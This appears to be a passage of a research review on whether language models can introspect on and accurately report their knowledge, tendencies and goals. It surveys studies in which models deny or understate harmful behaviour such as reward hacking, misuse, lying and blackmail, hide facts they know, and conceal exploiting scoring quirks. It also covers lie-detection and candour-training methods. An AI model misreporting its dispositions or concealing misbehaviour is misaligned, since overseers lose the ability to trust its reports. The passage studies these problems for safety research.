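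The experiment has weaknesses. It was unpublished when Nisbett and Wilson described it, each correlation rests on only five details, and averaging over participants can hide what individuals know about themselves. The researchers also deliberately chose some details that would affect the ratings in ways people wouldn't expect. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was hugely cited but no research programme had continued its work.

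It also doesn't show that people are poor at reporting their goals. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do, and denied only that people have direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. We can also compare a language model's reports about itself with an observer's account, but we can't infer from the human results which will be more accurate about the model's goals.

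Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied a demanding version of it to 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pair, they measured how strongly a model favoured one sentence in two ways:

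direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

asked = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question such as which sentence is better English

The first measure shows which sentence the model is more likely to produce, and the second shows which one it picks when asked. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

The choice of the other model matters, though, because every model resembles itself. The researchers compared each model with every other, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of these copies. On the pairs where models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models had understood the questions,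 since all of them judged grammar better than chance.

In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so that models couldn't agree merely because they all knew the right answer. Again, the models showed no special access to their own probabilities.

But the questions were about English, not about the model. By Evans's reasoning, a model should answer them by considering the sentences and has no particular reason to consult its own probabilities. The results show that a model can answer well without special access to itself, but they are weaker evidence that it couldn't report its probabilities if asked. The researchers note that fine-tuning or larger closed models might give a different result.

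Song, Hu and Mahowald's method raises doubts about more positive findings. Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B predicted its own responses better than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o is a very different model, and a model more similar to Llama might have predicted them as well as Llama did. They also suggest that models trained on insecure code can describe it because earlier training data already linked such code with descriptions of it. That explanation works less well for models that report arbitrary weights.

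### Does introspection require privileged access?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model that does no better than an outsider could still be introspecting. Comșa and Shanahan think it could, because they count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. This definition rules out much of what models say about themselves. For example, after writing a poem about elephants, Google's Gemini claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it had no way of doing.

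Comșa and Shanahan accept a different case, which involves the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random, but the model has no access to the setting. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". In both cases, the temperature affected the answer through the sentence Gemini had written.

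In the paper with the thermometer example, Song and colleagues reply that anyone could have read the sentence and drawn the same conclusion. They tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

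These results show that the method is unreliable, which Comșa and Shanahan had not ruled out. They presented their examples to clarify a concept and left measuring accuracy to later work. The results don't settle the definition, because even if a better model correctly inferred its temperature from its own sentences, the two sides would still disagree about what to call it.

For questions about knowledge, the weaker kind of introspection could be quite useful. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could answer a question several times in its hidden reasoning, check how much the answers agree and report its uncertainty. An outsider could do the same, but it would be convenient if the model did it unasked. To report a goal this way, a model would have to examine its behaviour in many situations, and another model with a record of that behaviour could do this at least as well. Developers who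 hope to learn about a goal before it shows in a model's behaviour need the stronger kind of introspection, because until then an outsider has no record of the goal to examine.

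## Whether confidence about facts is knowledge of oneself

The optimistic argument depends on well-calibrated confidence about facts being a form of self-knowledge, but that confidence may reflect only how difficult questions are in general. Students who have never seen their own marks can guess that they will do worse at quantum mechanics than at addition, because nearly everyone does. If models' confidence works the same way, there may be no self-knowledge to carry over to questions about goals.

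### Two models that know different things

Kadavath and colleagues raised the worry that training a model to estimate P(IK), the chance that it knows an answer, might only teach it how hard each question is in general. To test this, they used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. One had trained on a high-quality dataset four times, and the other had trained on it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

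The two models answered many of the same trivia questions correctly, so the researchers looked at the questions that only one model got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

| Who answered correctly | Average estimate from A | Average estimate from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the set of questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the same set the higher average. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much, since the averages differ by only about 6 percentage points.

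A model could produce this pattern without any special access to itself. Training on its own results might teach it that it is good at questions about sport and bad at questions about opera, but another model could learn the same thing from those results. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on A's results and, separately, on B's. The table shows the AUROC of the models' predictions, where higher is better.

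| | Predicting what A knows | Predicting what B knows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own knowledge better than A predicted B's, but A predicted its own knowledge no better than B did. B may have been the better predictor overall, which would have hidden A's advantage on its own questions. If the two effects add, the figures fit an advantage of about 0.013 for B overall and another 0.013 for a model predicting itself. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two models.

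Larger models gave no clearer sign of an advantage in predicting their own results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict each other's exam results as well as their own. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama even at predicting Llama's results, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, though, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have worked as well.

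### Twenty models, one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. The six sets of problems covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge, without first trying a task, what it in particular can do, beyond what it could infer from a signal that all models share.

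On the factual sets, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. On general knowledge, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. That scale only roughly predicted which questions the models got wrong. Its correlation with their performance was 0.59 overall, but 0.23 on the questions that divided them.

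The main test compares two models on questions that one says it can answer and the other says it can't, to see whether the confident model does better. An invented example with six questions shows how a model can seem to have self-knowledge and still fail this test.

| Question | A says it can | B says it can | A's answer | B's answer | Did the more confident model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
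| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | no | yes | wrong | right | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | right | right | – |
| 6 | no | no | wrong | wrong | – |

Each model is right on two of the three questions it says it can answer and on only one of the three it says it can't. This apparent self-knowledge comes entirely from question 5, which is easy for both models, and question 6, which is hard for both. On the first four questions, where the models' confidence differs, the more confident model does better only half the time.

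Moran and Whiting measured this link with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 in the example. Across pairs of models, τ averaged 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder maths set and 0.072 on the easier one. Even these small values partly reflect differences in overall ability. A weak model that always answers no will pass the test against a strong model that always answers yes, even though neither judges individual questions. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the link disappeared on every set except the easier maths problems.

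That exception had another cause. When asked only whether they could solve a maths problem, models trained for extended reasoning often solved it first, so their answer reported the result of an attempt. The link appeared mainly in pairs where one model had this training and the other didn't, with a median τ of 0.129. It was not significant when both models had the training or when neither did.

Trying a problem is a sensible way for a model to find out whether it can solve it, but anyone who reads the attempt learns the same thing, so this is not evidence of privileged access. Trying would also be of little use for questions about goals that are asked because the situation is too dangerous to try out.

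The test has a weakness of its own, because a model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure may both say yes. To get a finer measure, Moran and Whiting picked one or two typical models for each set and asked them about each question 20 times. They compared how often each model said yes with how many of the 20 models had said yes when asked about themselves. The group's answers predicted the model's success better than its own answers did in six of seven cases, and about equally well in the seventh. Averaging favours the group somewhat, but the result matches what Blandfort and Pawar found for behaviour.

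A model's signs of uncertainty can indicate which problems other models tend to get wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded maths problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answer changed. Among the problems a model had solved, its answer changed more often on those that more of the other models got wrong (average correlation 0.49).

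### Questions that divide the models

Models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so an ordinary test might miss self-knowledge even if it exists. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and another got wrong. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

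The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. They trained one probe to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly from Llama's activations at the end of the question. They trained others to make the same prediction about Llama from the activations of Qwen and Gemma as those models processed the same question. If Llama's activations contain information about what Llama knows, and the other models' activations lack that information, the first probe should predict best.

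A model's own activations gave little or no advantage on the full sets of questions. On the factual questions where models disagreed, the activations gave a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave none in maths. This is probably because whether a model knows a fact depends on what it happens to have stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts.

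The advantage was also small. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3 32B, the reported figures imply that the three original models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models disagreed, little or no better than chance. Even the best layers reached only about 0.59.

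Choosing only questions on which the models disagree also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma knows an answer and Llama doesn't. If Gemma's activations show that Gemma knows it, a probe that uses them to predict Llama's result will be pushed toward the wrong prediction. Some of the measured advantage may come from this effect, but the effect can only occur if Gemma's activations contain information about what Gemma in particular knows. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but the evidence that such information exists is fairly good, at least for facts.

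### What is inside and what comes out

Ashuach and colleagues examined activations, whereas Moran and Whiting examined what models said. Their results are compatible if a model can contain information about what it knows without expressing it in its answers. A tree's rings record its age, but we wouldn't say that the tree knows how old it is. A developer who wants to learn about a model by asking it can use only the information that its answers express.

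Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, give an example of the gap. They gave six open models definitions and asked for the words defined. When the word was "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Yet it always picked "unilateralism" from a list of four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". When the researchers rejected its first answer and asked whether it knew the word, it answered no.

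Across the whole experiment, signals computed from the models distinguished the words they could name from those they couldn't, and two of these signals were available before a model had written anything. The models' stated confidence did no better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had asked how confident the models were of recognising the word in a list, which they could often do even when they couldn't name it.

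Other studies find a similar gap with more direct questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results for assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time. Their stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same questions had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that probes recovered well-calibrated confidence from a model whose stated forecasts were overconfident. It concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

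A successful probe is not enough to show that a model has knowledge of itself. Researchers train probes on records of right and wrong answers, so a probe may simply detect how hard the question is. Before calling the signal self-knowledge, researchers need to make a comparison with other models' activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

A model's written reasoning can also contain useful information that doesn't affect its final answer. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of a model's reasoning about whether it could solve it, including counts of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six sets, this classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no answers. The difference was largest on the law questions, where Gemini Flash's answers had an AUROC of 0.47 and the classifier's predictions had 0.79. Features of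 the question alone gave 0.66, so the reasoning added information beyond the difficulty visible in the question.

It is also not entirely clear what the internal signals mean. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not it is true. For instance, a model that strongly associates Australia with Sydney might wrongly name Sydney as the capital, and its activations could look much like those for a real fact. This makes the signal unreliable for catching errors, but it could still be a basis for self-knowledge, because whether a model is recalling something is a fact about that model.

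### Does training close the gap?

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models to report what they know. They asked about each trivia question in two separate conversations, once to get an answer and once to ask whether the model knew the answer. They scored the self-reports with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a model says it knows when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model with equal rates scores 0, whether those rates are high or low.

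Standard training methods can't easily adjust a model based on how well its statements in two separate conversations match, so the researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy on both questions, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for a self-report that matched its result. Rewarding only the match lowered accuracy, because a model can match perfectly by getting everything wrong and saying it knows nothing.

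This training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02. The reported figures imply that the model claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and 71% and 31% afterwards. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 without this training. The small model's higher score may not reflect better self-knowledge, because the two models get different questions wrong and some mistakes are easier to foresee than others.

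Part of the improvement came from information the models already had. Before training, the yes-or-no answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a d′ of only 0.20, but the probabilities behind those answers had an AUROC of 0.67, which would normally correspond to a d′ of about 0.6. Training raised the AUROC to 0.75 and the d′ to 0.93, so it improved the underlying signal and made the answers reflect it better.

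Better calibration alone doesn't make a model much better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. When Park and colleagues used another method to train Qwen2.5 3B in calibration, its calibration error fell from 73% to 2%, but its d′, which measures that ability, rose only from 0.29 to 0.41, which is still low.

The gains carried over to other sets of trivia questions and to a new format in which the model could reply "I don't know". But a model that had become better at judging how hard questions are in general would also improve on those tests. An experiment with invented facts is more informative. The researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

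General difficulty doesn't explain that result well, because whether this model could answer a fictional question depended mainly on whether it had been taught the answer. Still, the model might only have recognised questions it had seen during training. Recognising a question is a kind of knowledge about one's own past, but it isn't the same as checking whether one can answer.

A model that checks its current state should notice when its knowledge changes. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* by teaching seven models new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which ones they could answer. The AUROC of these judgements fell most in Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.74 to 0.52, while the model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. Training it further to judge its own knowledge raised the AUROC to 0.79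 and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

These results suggest that models judge their knowledge partly from learned cues that go out of date. They could also reflect wider damage from teaching the new facts, which in one experiment with Qwen2.5 7B lowered accuracy on questions outside the training set from 67% to 55%. However, a gentler method that left this accuracy intact still reduced the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.60.

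Self-judgement doesn't go entirely out of date, though. Fu and colleagues also trained a separate set of weight changes for judging knowledge and kept these fixed while they taught the model two more batches of facts. The AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.75. It stayed at about 0.80 when they retrained these weights after each batch.

### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive test could combine invented facts with a comparison between models. Researchers would make two copies of one model and choose at random which invented facts to teach each copy. Each copy's training documents would mention every person and place equally often, omitting only the facts not assigned to that copy, so a familiar name would not reveal whether the copy knew the answer. The test questions would use new wording, so recognising a question wouldn't help either. Both copies would then receive the same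 training in self-report, using only ordinary trivia.

Each copy would state its confidence on every question without first writing out an attempt. The researchers would compare that confidence with the copy's own results and with the other copy's. The general difficulty of the questions couldn't favour either copy, because the facts each one learned were chosen at random. If each copy's confidence matched its own results clearly better than it matched the other copy's, that would be evidence that models can report what they in particular know.

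If the confidence matched both copies' results equally well, probes could help explain why. If the probes could identify which facts each copy knew, that would show the information was present but didn't reach the answers. If the probes failed too, it would be more likely that confidence on ordinary trivia mostly reflects general difficulty.

Finally, the researchers would teach each copy the facts it had missed, with no further training in self-report. If the copy's confidence on those facts rose immediately, its self-reports would appear to reflect its current knowledge. If its confidence stayed low, its self-reports would depend on outdated information about what it knew. The same weakness in reports about goals would be serious, because developers would most need those reports after further training had changed the model.

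## Whether wrong reports show ignorance or misreporting

Suppose a model predicts that it will never give way to a user and then gives way in a third of conversations. It may have had no information about this tendency, or it may have misreported, meaning that its answer conflicted with information it had. Misreporting doesn't require an intention to deceive, since training can teach a model a stock answer about itself. If models misreport, they may already know about their goals, and developers mainly need to make them more candid, which won't help if the models are ignorant.

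A model's answers alone can't show whether a wrong report comes from ignorance or misreporting. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a consistent misreport can look exactly like an invented answer, or like a sincere one that the model picked up from descriptions of other AI systems.

### Why models might know more than they report

Perez and Long describe several pressures that could make a model's statements about itself inaccurate. They focus mainly on statements about consciousness and desires, but the pressures also apply to statements about harmful tendencies. One pressure comes from the human writing that models imitate, and another comes from human feedback. Developers may reward a model for describing itself as they believe it to be, even if they are mistaken. Feedback can also bias self-reports by accident, as when a romantic chatbot learns to claim feelings because users like it.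 More speculatively, an advanced system might make false statements about itself to help it reach an objective, and these could be effective because people have no good way to check them.

Human feedback would mostly discourage models from reporting harmful tendencies. A rater who reads "I would blackmail the engineer in about a third of these cases" will probably mark the answer down, even if it is true. Training could therefore stop a model from reporting a tendency without removing the tendency or the model's information about it.

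Training can teach a model to give false answers about facts it knows. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests and the Falun Gong movement but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently know facts that their training taught them to suppress.

The same pressures could also make a denial true. Perez and Long note that if developers train a model both to be truthful and to deny having a certain preference, the model can satisfy both demands only by not having the preference.

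### How flattering the answers are

The table shows how many percentage points the average predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study were above (+) or below (−) the models' measured behaviour. The models made these predictions from only a description of each situation.

| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
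| Airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misuse under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Exam knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 |

*Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.*

The average drop of 15 points mentioned earlier comes from the differences for the six kinds of harmful behaviour. The drop shrank to 9 points when the models saw the exact test items. For exam knowledge, a higher prediction makes a model look better.

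A flattering answer can be more accurate than an unflattering one. On reward hacking, the models' predictions about themselves were nearly right on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were far too high. On exams, the models' flattering predictions about themselves were still too low.

The largest understatement, 42 points, was in the misuse test, which uses the PropensityBench benchmark. Most of it can't be due to naming the model, because the answers about AI agents in general were also 35 points too low. All the models predicted 0% for themselves in every situation, but their predictions for AI agents in general varied by situation and had a correlation of +0.26 with their own behaviour. After they had seen the actual scenarios, the correlation was +0.43 for the general question and only +0.06 for the question about themselves.

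The models therefore had useful information about when AI agents misuse tools, but left it out of their answers about themselves. The information they suppressed was general knowledge, since they gave it freely when asked about other systems. When the researchers asked six of the models about each of the six by name, the models denied misuse for all six. A model hiding only its own misuse would have no obvious reason to deny misuse by the others.

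Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether asking about "you" added any private knowledge. For each model, they tested whether

answer about itself − answer about AI agents in general

rose and fell with

its measured rate − the other models' average rate

If a model knew where it was unusually prone to misbehave, its answers about itself should have been higher there than its general answers. But the correlations for four versions of the questions ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This test can't detect information that never affects an answer, so a model could still have private knowledge that it flatly denies.

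Some of the denials may be statements of intention rather than signs of ignorance or misreporting. The six smaller models gave an answer of exactly 0% on 72% of the questions about themselves, compared with 49% of the same questions about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar noticed that "would you" tended to draw a statement of policy, such as "I would not", whereas the general question drew an estimate of frequency. A person who says "I won't be late" is also stating an intention.

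### Asking without requiring an admission

Survey researchers use a method called the list experiment for questions that people are reluctant to answer honestly. Respondents see a list of statements and say only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. In an invented example, a model says on average that it would do 2.1 of four harmless things. When the list also includes "drop a correct answer because the user objects", the average rises to 2.4. The estimated rate for the sensitive behaviour is the difference:

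rate = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30%

A reply of "3" doesn't reveal which three things the model meant, so it can deny any one of them.

Blandfort and Pawar ran list experiments with the six smaller models on sycophancy, reward hacking, airline policy and misuse, repeating each question about 100 times. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10).

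This is evidence against the idea that the models knew where they misbehaved and kept quiet to avoid being caught, but it is weaker evidence against a trained habit of denial. Anonymity helps people who fear the consequences of an honest answer, but a model that has learned to treat a behaviour as something it never does may also leave it out of the count. The method also requires the model to count correctly without writing out its answer to each item.

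Other ways of making admissions easier mostly failed too. The clearest exception was a prompt written in slang, with the added claim that models do this all the time. Given this prompt, Llama 4 Maverick admitted some misuse in 9 of 23 situations, and its answers had a correlation of +0.47 with its behaviour. The other models gave only denials or noise. Across the variants, prompts that drew more admissions generally made the predictions worse indicators of where the model misbehaved.

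More explicit questions, however, led models to deny the behaviour more strongly. When the researchers described reward hacking as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The answers seem to have depended on how bad the behaviour sounded, since a fuller description should have helped a model that was trying to forecast its behaviour.

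Some models rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they gave way most. Blandfort and Pawar partly corrected for this by using results from other subjects to decide whether to reverse a model's answers. For one method, in which models compared pairs of situations, this raised the correlation from +0.23 to +0.35. Those answers contained more information than they appeared to, though not necessarily about the particular model.

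### Rewarding candour

Several studies have tried to reduce the penalty for admissions by training models to be candid. In OpenAI's study of confessions, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had a model complete a task and then report which instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed them and what it was unsure about. Another model scored this report for accuracy, and the score did not affect the reward for the task. The first model could therefore admit to cheating without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

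These confessions concern past actions. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, which improved its reports somewhat. The researchers examined failed confessions from before and after training and found confusion and ambiguous cases but no deliberate omissions, so there was apparently little misreporting to remove. In one experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words, and by the end it confessed to this nearly every time. The researchers did not run this experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

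Rowan Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that lie, including some that researchers had trained to lie about particular facts. They trained the models to be honest about unrelated matters and checked whether the models still lied. Training on honest self-reports raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five test settings. More general honesty training raised it to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study. The researchers also tried rewarding only honesty in a marked section of the output, but this worked no better than making the assistant more honest overall.

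The summary also reports that models could often recognise their own lies when asked about them separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. These results mostly concern facts that the models knew but misreported. The study therefore shows that training can reduce misreporting, but it does not show that misreporting explains poor self-predictions.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with a stronger tendency to conceal its behavior. Other researchers had trained the model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were scored, such as extra credit for mentioning a country's population, and never to admit exploiting them.

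Dietz and colleagues gave the model an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which they switched off while the model answered a question and on while it reviewed its answer. Training the adapter to be candid therefore couldn't change the model's ordinary answers. To create the training examples, the researchers gave models tasks with either neutral instructions or instructions that encouraged misbehaviour. They then gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote honest reviews to train the adapter on.

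| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An adapter trained without any examples related to reward hacking did about as well. The ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, which may explain part of its disadvantage. But in its own reviews, the model often named the invented quirks, which an outsider could not have known.

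Most of these reviews concern past actions. The researchers also switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked the model about its behaviour in general. In one reply, it said that it asks users for tips in German and compliments them excessively in Chinese. This is the closest these three studies come to testing reports about standing dispositions, but Dietz and colleagues give only examples and no success rate. Many of the reviews also cited an invented Oxford study, so the model had probably learned about the quirks partly from text that described them. No such text exists for a tendency that a model has picked up without anyone noticing.

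The reviews rarely caught made-up statistics unless the training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no knowledge of the error to report.

Models can also rely on clues in the text when they review answers. The researchers tested this by showing answers with instructions that didn't match them. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points when a Gemma model reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when a Gemma model reviewed answers from a Qwen model, for which it had only visible clues. The researchers conclude that clues and the model's knowledge of its own reasoning contributed about equally, though the estimate is rough.

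### What an honest answer costs

Saying "I don't know" suits the helpful, honest character that post-training is meant to create. Developers also encourage it, and Perez and Long mention that ChatGPT's developers trained it to say when it was unsure. But a model that admits it might blackmail someone contradicts that character. A model could therefore know its harmful tendencies as well as it knows the limits of its factual knowledge, yet report them less reliably.

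One objection is that misreporting is common for knowledge too, since models often guess instead of admitting ignorance, as the guessing rates of some leading models show. However, the incentive to guess comes largely from how tests are scored, which developers can change. Researchers have also found some of the unreported knowledge in models' probabilities and activations, but the studies of natural dispositions described so far have found nothing comparable.

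If models misreport their tendencies mainly because the truth would reflect badly on them, they should report their harmless tendencies well. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) offers some support for this. Tagliabue and Dung asked Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters on the models' favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The models' stated preferences correlated with their choices, though the strength of the correlation varied by model and condition. However, the match doesn't require self-knowledge, because a topic that a model readily names when asked may also attract it in a room.

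Models also answered other harmless questions poorly, and misreporting can't easily explain these failures. As described earlier, models given only a description were bad at predicting which exam subjects they would do best in, although they had no reason to hide a weakness in chemistry. They also misjudged how responsive they were to users.

### Telling ignorance from misreporting

For facts, researchers can tell ignorance from misreporting by finding out what a model believes and comparing that with what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this to avoid mistaking a well-informed model for an honest one. The method is hard to apply even for facts. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie for experiments often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier tests of lie detectors hard to interpret.

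Lie detectors also can't yet show whether a model's wrong reports about its dispositions come from ignorance or misreporting. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies by open models. On new kinds of cases, the detectors barely outperformed models that had only been told to look for lies.

Several results would still help to distinguish ignorance from misreporting.

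| Possible result | What it would suggest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| While a model answers 0%, a probe reads its true rate from its activations better than from other models' activations | Misreporting | Blandfort and Pawar propose a probe but did not test one |
| Reports are good for harmless tendencies and poor for harmful ones that are equally hard to predict | Misreporting | Mixed |
| After training in candour, a model's reports fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour | Misreporting | Some support for invented quirks, none yet for natural tendencies |
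| Models admit to more misbehaviour but are no better at saying where it occurs | Ignorance | Usual result of changing the prompt |

Researchers could test this more directly by implanting tendencies themselves. They could train copies of a model to defer to users at different rates in different subjects, with the rates chosen at random for each copy and never described in words. They would first ask each copy about its rates. If a copy's answers matched its own pattern no better than the other copies' patterns, the most likely explanation would be ignorance, since nothing had yet trained it to deny that particular pattern.

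If the answers did fit, the researchers would train the copies to describe themselves as firm and check that their behaviour hadn't changed. They would then train the copies to answer honestly about unrelated matters. If each copy went back to describing its own pattern, it must have kept the information while describing itself as firm. If the copies said they gave way but could no longer say where, the training to describe themselves as firm had probably destroyed the information or cut it off from their answers. In that case, developers would need to ask a model about harmful tendencies before post-training teaches it how to describe itself.

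## Whether there is a settled goal to report

A model can be ignorant of a fact about itself, or misreport it, only if the fact exists. Whether a model knows who wrote *Middlemarch* is settled before anyone asks, and a model that can name the author in one conversation can usually do so in the next. But what it wants may not be settled. It might favour one outcome when writing a news article and another when writing a school essay, with no overall preference behind the two choices. If it then named one of those outcomes as its goal, the report would be misleading, but better self-knowledge wouldn't have improved it.

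People don't always have a settled preference to report either. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic showed in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant. This helps explain why someone may choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. The paper distinguishes these constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", where a person answers without having any preference. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A and can truthfully say so, while someone with a non-attitude can truthfully say only that they have no preference.

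This view doesn't explain all the poor self-reports described earlier. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models failed to predict tendencies that were stable within each test, though much less stable in newly written scenarios. The view is therefore more plausible for goals than for these tendencies, because goals by definition hold across situations.

### Fitting a ranking to choices

The main evidence that models do have settled wants comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked them to answer "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

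They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, as if the value varied a little each time the question came up. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. The fitting procedure looks for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices.

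In a hypothetical example, a model chooses a malaria cure over $1,000 in 84% of trials, and $1,000 over a parrot in 69%. If all the spreads are equal, the fitted values imply it will choose the cure over the parrot 93% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction on choices they left out of the fitting. If the model preferred the parrot to the cure, its choices would form a cycle, and no ranking could fit them all.

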